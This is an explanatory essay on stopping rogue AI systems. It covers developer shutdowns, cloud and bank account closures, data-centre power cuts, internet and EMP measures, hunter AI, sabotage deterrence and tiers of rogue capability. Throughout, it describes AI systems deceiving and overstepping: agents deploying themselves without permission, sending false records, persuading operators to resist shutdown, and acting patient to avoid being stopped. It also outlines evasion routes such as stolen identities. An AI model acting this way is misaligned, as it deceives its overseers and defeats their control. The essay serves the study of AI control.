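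A rogue system might not need to leave its builder's machines. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that these companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Such a group would have excellent hardware and plenty of ordinary activity to hide in, but the company could switch it off as soon as someone found it.

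### What companies can switch off

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) sets out the possible responses in six steps. The developer first watches for trouble, then can cancel the system's passwords and network connections, and then can shut down the model. If this fails, the operator of the data centre can switch off the building, network companies can cut its connections, and finally the electricity company can cut its power. Each step is less precise than the one before it and harms more people who have nothing to do with the incident.

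The developer's own off switch is by far the cheapest way to stop a rogue system. The developer loses some business, and the switch works within minutes if the developer knows where the system is running. That can be hard to know. OpenAI found another version of its research model running nine days after it stopped the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. The switch also doesn't stop copies on other people's machines.

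Cloud providers can close the accounts a rogue system uses to rent computers, and banks can freeze its payments. Both already do this to criminals, so they have the staff and procedures. But they will sometimes cut off innocent customers, and a capable system could come back with a stolen identity, pay a person to open an account, or move to a provider in a country that doesn't cooperate.

Stopping a rogue system also requires knowing which company to call. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point out that the organisation able to stop a system may be neither its developer nor its owner. Officials would have to work out where the incident started, choose the least disruptive measure that would end it, reach the people who control that measure, and check that it worked. They could prepare much of this in advance, as chemical plants do when they install emergency shutdown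 systems.

### What a government can order

Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that adapts a licensed model into an agent for commercial hacking and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and starts demanding payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm false records, so the firm sees nothing wrong. The model's developer has no control over the firm's version, so it can't shut the agent down.

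Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and legally cut the electricity to a data centre running a rogue system. If the companies refused to act, the realistic option would be a court order, which takes time. Even if officials got the power cut, backup generators might keep the data centre running, as they did in two recent cases when data centres lost their connection to the grid.

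In a desperate emergency, officials would probably act first and argue about the law afterwards. The legal gap therefore matters most when a system is only moderately dangerous, and a judge or a power company could reasonably doubt that such a drastic step was necessary. A capable system could encourage those doubts by deceiving its operators or persuading some of them to defend it.

On 18 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order to advance the creation of an AI kill switch, and members of Congress have proposed requiring one. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. The objection in the title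 is fair, since a British switch would do little about a superintelligence running in the United States.

A government may also misidentify its attacker. In one of the exercises in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played the president's top security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was responsible, because the answer would shape the response to other countries. A rogue system that used stolen Chinese servers could look very much like the Chinese government, and an American president who retaliated would face a crisis with China as well as the rogue system.

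### Measures for the whole world

If copies of a rogue system are running in many countries, switching off one building at a time may be too slow. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice: shutting down the internet, setting off nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics, and releasing AI programs to hunt the rogue system.

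The easiest part of the internet to attack may be the domain name system, which converts names, such as those of websites, into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run its root servers. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all 12 shut down their servers, most lookups would fail, but only after about a day, because other computers keep temporary copies of the information. Even then, a rogue system could keep operating by saving the numerical addresses it needed, since the names exist for people's convenience.

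Governments could instead order the large backbone companies to stop telling other networks how to reach them. This would make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but many of those companies are outside the United States, and a capable system might find other routes. Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would remain. Vermeer also notes that a shutdown only contains the system. People would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise this without the internet.

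A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion creates a field strong enough to do this over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. An ordinary building with metal walls and no windows weakens the field tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid around them failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

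Fighting a rogue system with AI programs could do less damage to everyone else. Vermeer describes "digital vermin" that would spread from machine to machine and take up computing power that the rogue system could otherwise use, and "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete its copies. The hunters could run on entire data centres while the rogue system relied on stolen hardware. But a hunter has to break into computers, spread and adapt to a clever opponent, which makes it a lot like a rogue system. If its makers restrict it enough to be sure of controlling it, it may lose to the rogue system.

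| Measure | Main cost | Delay | Likely reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer shuts down its model | Lost business | Minutes to days | Copies are running elsewhere |
| Cloud providers and banks close accounts | Innocent customers lose service | Hours to days | Stolen identities and uncooperative countries |
| Court orders a data centre to close | Other users of the building lose service | Days or longer | The system moves before the order arrives |
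| Electricity company cuts power | Other customers may lose power too | Long, for legal reasons | Backup generators |
| Root servers shut down | Most websites stop working | About a day | The system uses numerical addresses |
| Backbone companies withdraw their routes | Almost all online services stop | Short, once every company agrees | Other routes |
| Crews disconnect exchanges and cables | Severe disruption to trade and hospitals | Probably too long to be useful | Satellites and private connections |
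| Electromagnetic pulses | Ruined power grids and possible nuclear war | Unknown pauses between explosions | Buildings protect the chips |
| Hunter AI | The hunter might escape control | Nobody is known to have built one | Its restrictions make it too weak |

The delays for companies and courts are rough guesses, since nobody has tried these measures against a capable rogue system. Vermeer thinks hunter programs are more likely to work than the other global measures but calls them highly speculative. He left out local measures such as cutting power to one data centre. He concludes that local and national responses planned with other countries would be more useful than a single drastic act by the United States. He deliberately considered only the worst kind of rogue system, so his study does not prove that rogue systems in general are unstoppable.

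### Stronger AI against weaker AI

Kaplan and other optimists expect good AI to protect people from bad AI. Against a weaker rogue system, the defenders would have better models and far more chips. They could also work openly with the companies that make the software under attack.

Extra computing power helps defenders find flaws in software, but it doesn't make attack impossible, because a rogue system may need only one flaw. Suppose the defenders have 100 times as much compute as the rogue system, and each side's chance of finding a given flaw first is proportional to its compute. The defenders would find about 99% of the flaws first, but if the software has 1,000 flaws, the rogue system would still find about ten before they do.

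A head start can help defenders more than extra compute, because it gives them time to search the most important software for flaws before any attacker has a comparable model. AISI calls such a period an "adaptation buffer". But its value depends on how quickly people can repair the flaws the model finds.

Two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites, show how this can work. Security researchers found them with the help of OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's developers published emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken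 into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of widespread attacks.

Defence did fairly well here. AI helped defenders find the flaws, and the worst fears had not come true five days after the repair was released. But server owners still had to install it. If 10 million servers had the flaw and 99% were repaired within a week, 100,000 would still be open to attack. Publishing a repair also shows attackers where to look, so the most dangerous time for owners who are slow to install it may begin when it is released.

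Encryption takes even longer to replace. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and are not naming the algorithms or publishing the methods. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their switch to newer standards, which the weaknesses don't affect.

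This is almost what an optimist would hope for, because the strongest models belonged to companies that warned the authorities instead of exploiting what they had found. If a rogue system had made the discovery first, nobody would have been warned. But two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third developer might find them too, and keeping the method secret can't prevent that. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch to new encryption in the first half of 2027, and many organisations with less money and expertise will take longer. Open-weight models have recently taken four to ten months to catch up with closed ones, so the head start could run out before everyone has switched. New encryption also can't protect messages that somebody has already copied.

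A head start helps defenders most when a few competent organisations control the thing that needs fixing. A cloud company can repair a million of its own machines in a day. A head start helps much less with hospital equipment that nobody updates, or with problems outside software, such as a new toxin or a convincing lie told to an employee. Attackers also gain more from AI in some respects. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of human experts has been the main limit on what cyberattacks achieve, and that AI will ease it. Defenders are short of experts too, but unlike attackers, they still need permission, testing and cooperation before they can change a working system.

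All of this assumes that the stronger AI is on the defenders' side and doesn't share the rogue system's flaws. Its builders would also have to let it take some actions without human approval, because waiting for approval every time may make it too slow to stop a rogue system that acts freely.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also prevent a rival from finishing a dangerous system. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers won't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

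If one state tried aggressively to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with secret cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and could go as far as bombing the data centres. Each state would know this, so none would gain much by racing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the great powers are already in roughly this position, because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

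The proposal is attractive partly because it doesn't require states to trust each other, and because a rival that fears domination by the winner has a strong reason to carry out the threat. It could also give a cautious government an excuse to slow its own companies down. For now, a state that hid its project by spreading it over many small sites would probably fall behind, because training on scattered machines is far from the frontier.

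However, nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everybody can see, while sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, when nobody is sure how close the rival is. Kaplan's objection to satellite inspections applies here too. Spies could help, but they might miss a new training method known to a dozen people.

How sure a state must be of the threat before it attacks a rival's project depends partly on the risk of war. Suppose a state values avoiding the rival's domination at 100 and avoiding a war at 500. A missile strike has an 80% chance of stopping the project and a 10% chance of starting a war. The strike is worthwhile only if the state is more than 62.5% sure that the project would otherwise succeed, because 0.8 × 62.5 equals 0.1 × 500. A secret cyberattack with a 30% chance of working and a 1% chance of starting a war is worthwhile above about 17%.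 States would therefore try secret sabotage first, perhaps many times and sometimes on false alarms, and would hesitate over a strike until it might be too late.

Repeated sabotage could cause an accident. A cyberattack might damage the monitoring software that keeps a dangerous model contained, or lead the victim to hide its laboratory and drop its remaining safety tests. A strike can also stop a training run far more easily than erase a finished model, because any sensible government would keep several copies of the weights underground. Deterrence might therefore reduce the chance that anyone builds a rogue superintelligence, but it would help little once there are copies of one in several countries.

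### Three kinds of rogue system

People who argue about whether we could stop a rogue AI often have very different systems in mind. A weak agent that escapes from one company is the easiest to stop. It depends on a few machines and passwords, makes mistakes, and has no plan for losing them. AISI and OpenAI both stopped their misbehaving agents once they understood what was happening, although OpenAI's had already harmed another company. Existing tools are good enough for this case. The main danger is what the agent does before anyone notices, and better monitoring would let people use those tools sooner.

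A capable agent with many copies is much harder to remove. If somebody retrained an open-weight model to spread and earn money, no developer could switch it off, and its copies would be in countries with different laws. Defenders would have to repair software, remove copies and freeze payments until the agent spread more slowly than they deleted it. They might never eradicate it. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that the Conficker worm exploited before the worm appeared in 2008, yet Conficker still infected millions of computers and remained on hundreds of thousands of them years later. A worm that could think would presumably be even harder to eradicate. But companies and governments would probably have stronger models than the agent, so they could contain the damage if they prepared early and kept their lead.

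Most of these advantages disappear against a superintelligence. If the first one goes rogue, no stronger AI will exist to oppose it. Its builder's earlier models might have more computing power, but nobody knows how much extra hardware would make up for a large difference in ability. A superintelligence could also make several defences fail together. Colgan and colleagues note that a capable system might persuade the people who would order a shutdown, break the software that would carry it out, and falsify the records that would show a problem. So it would be a mistake to calculate the chance of total failure by multiplying each defence's small chance of failing, as if the failures were independent.

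Some researchers still think that hardening the targets could work. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses an optimistic RAND paper on designing "practical safeguards" to protect American infrastructure from a superintelligence. Safeguards that worked would also protect people from a superintelligence that obeyed a hostile state or company, whereas aligning a superintelligence with its owner's wishes would not. But the safeguards would have to withstand attacks that no human has thought of, and nobody can test them against a superintelligence before one exists.

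A superintelligence would at first depend on people to run power stations, repair data centres and make new chips. Vermeer's worst case assumes a system that no longer needs human maintainers, and people would probably have to build a great many robots before that was true. Until then, they could cut off its supply of hardware if they agreed to. A system that understood this would have good reason to be useful and patient, so people would have little evidence that they should stop it during the period when stopping it was easiest.
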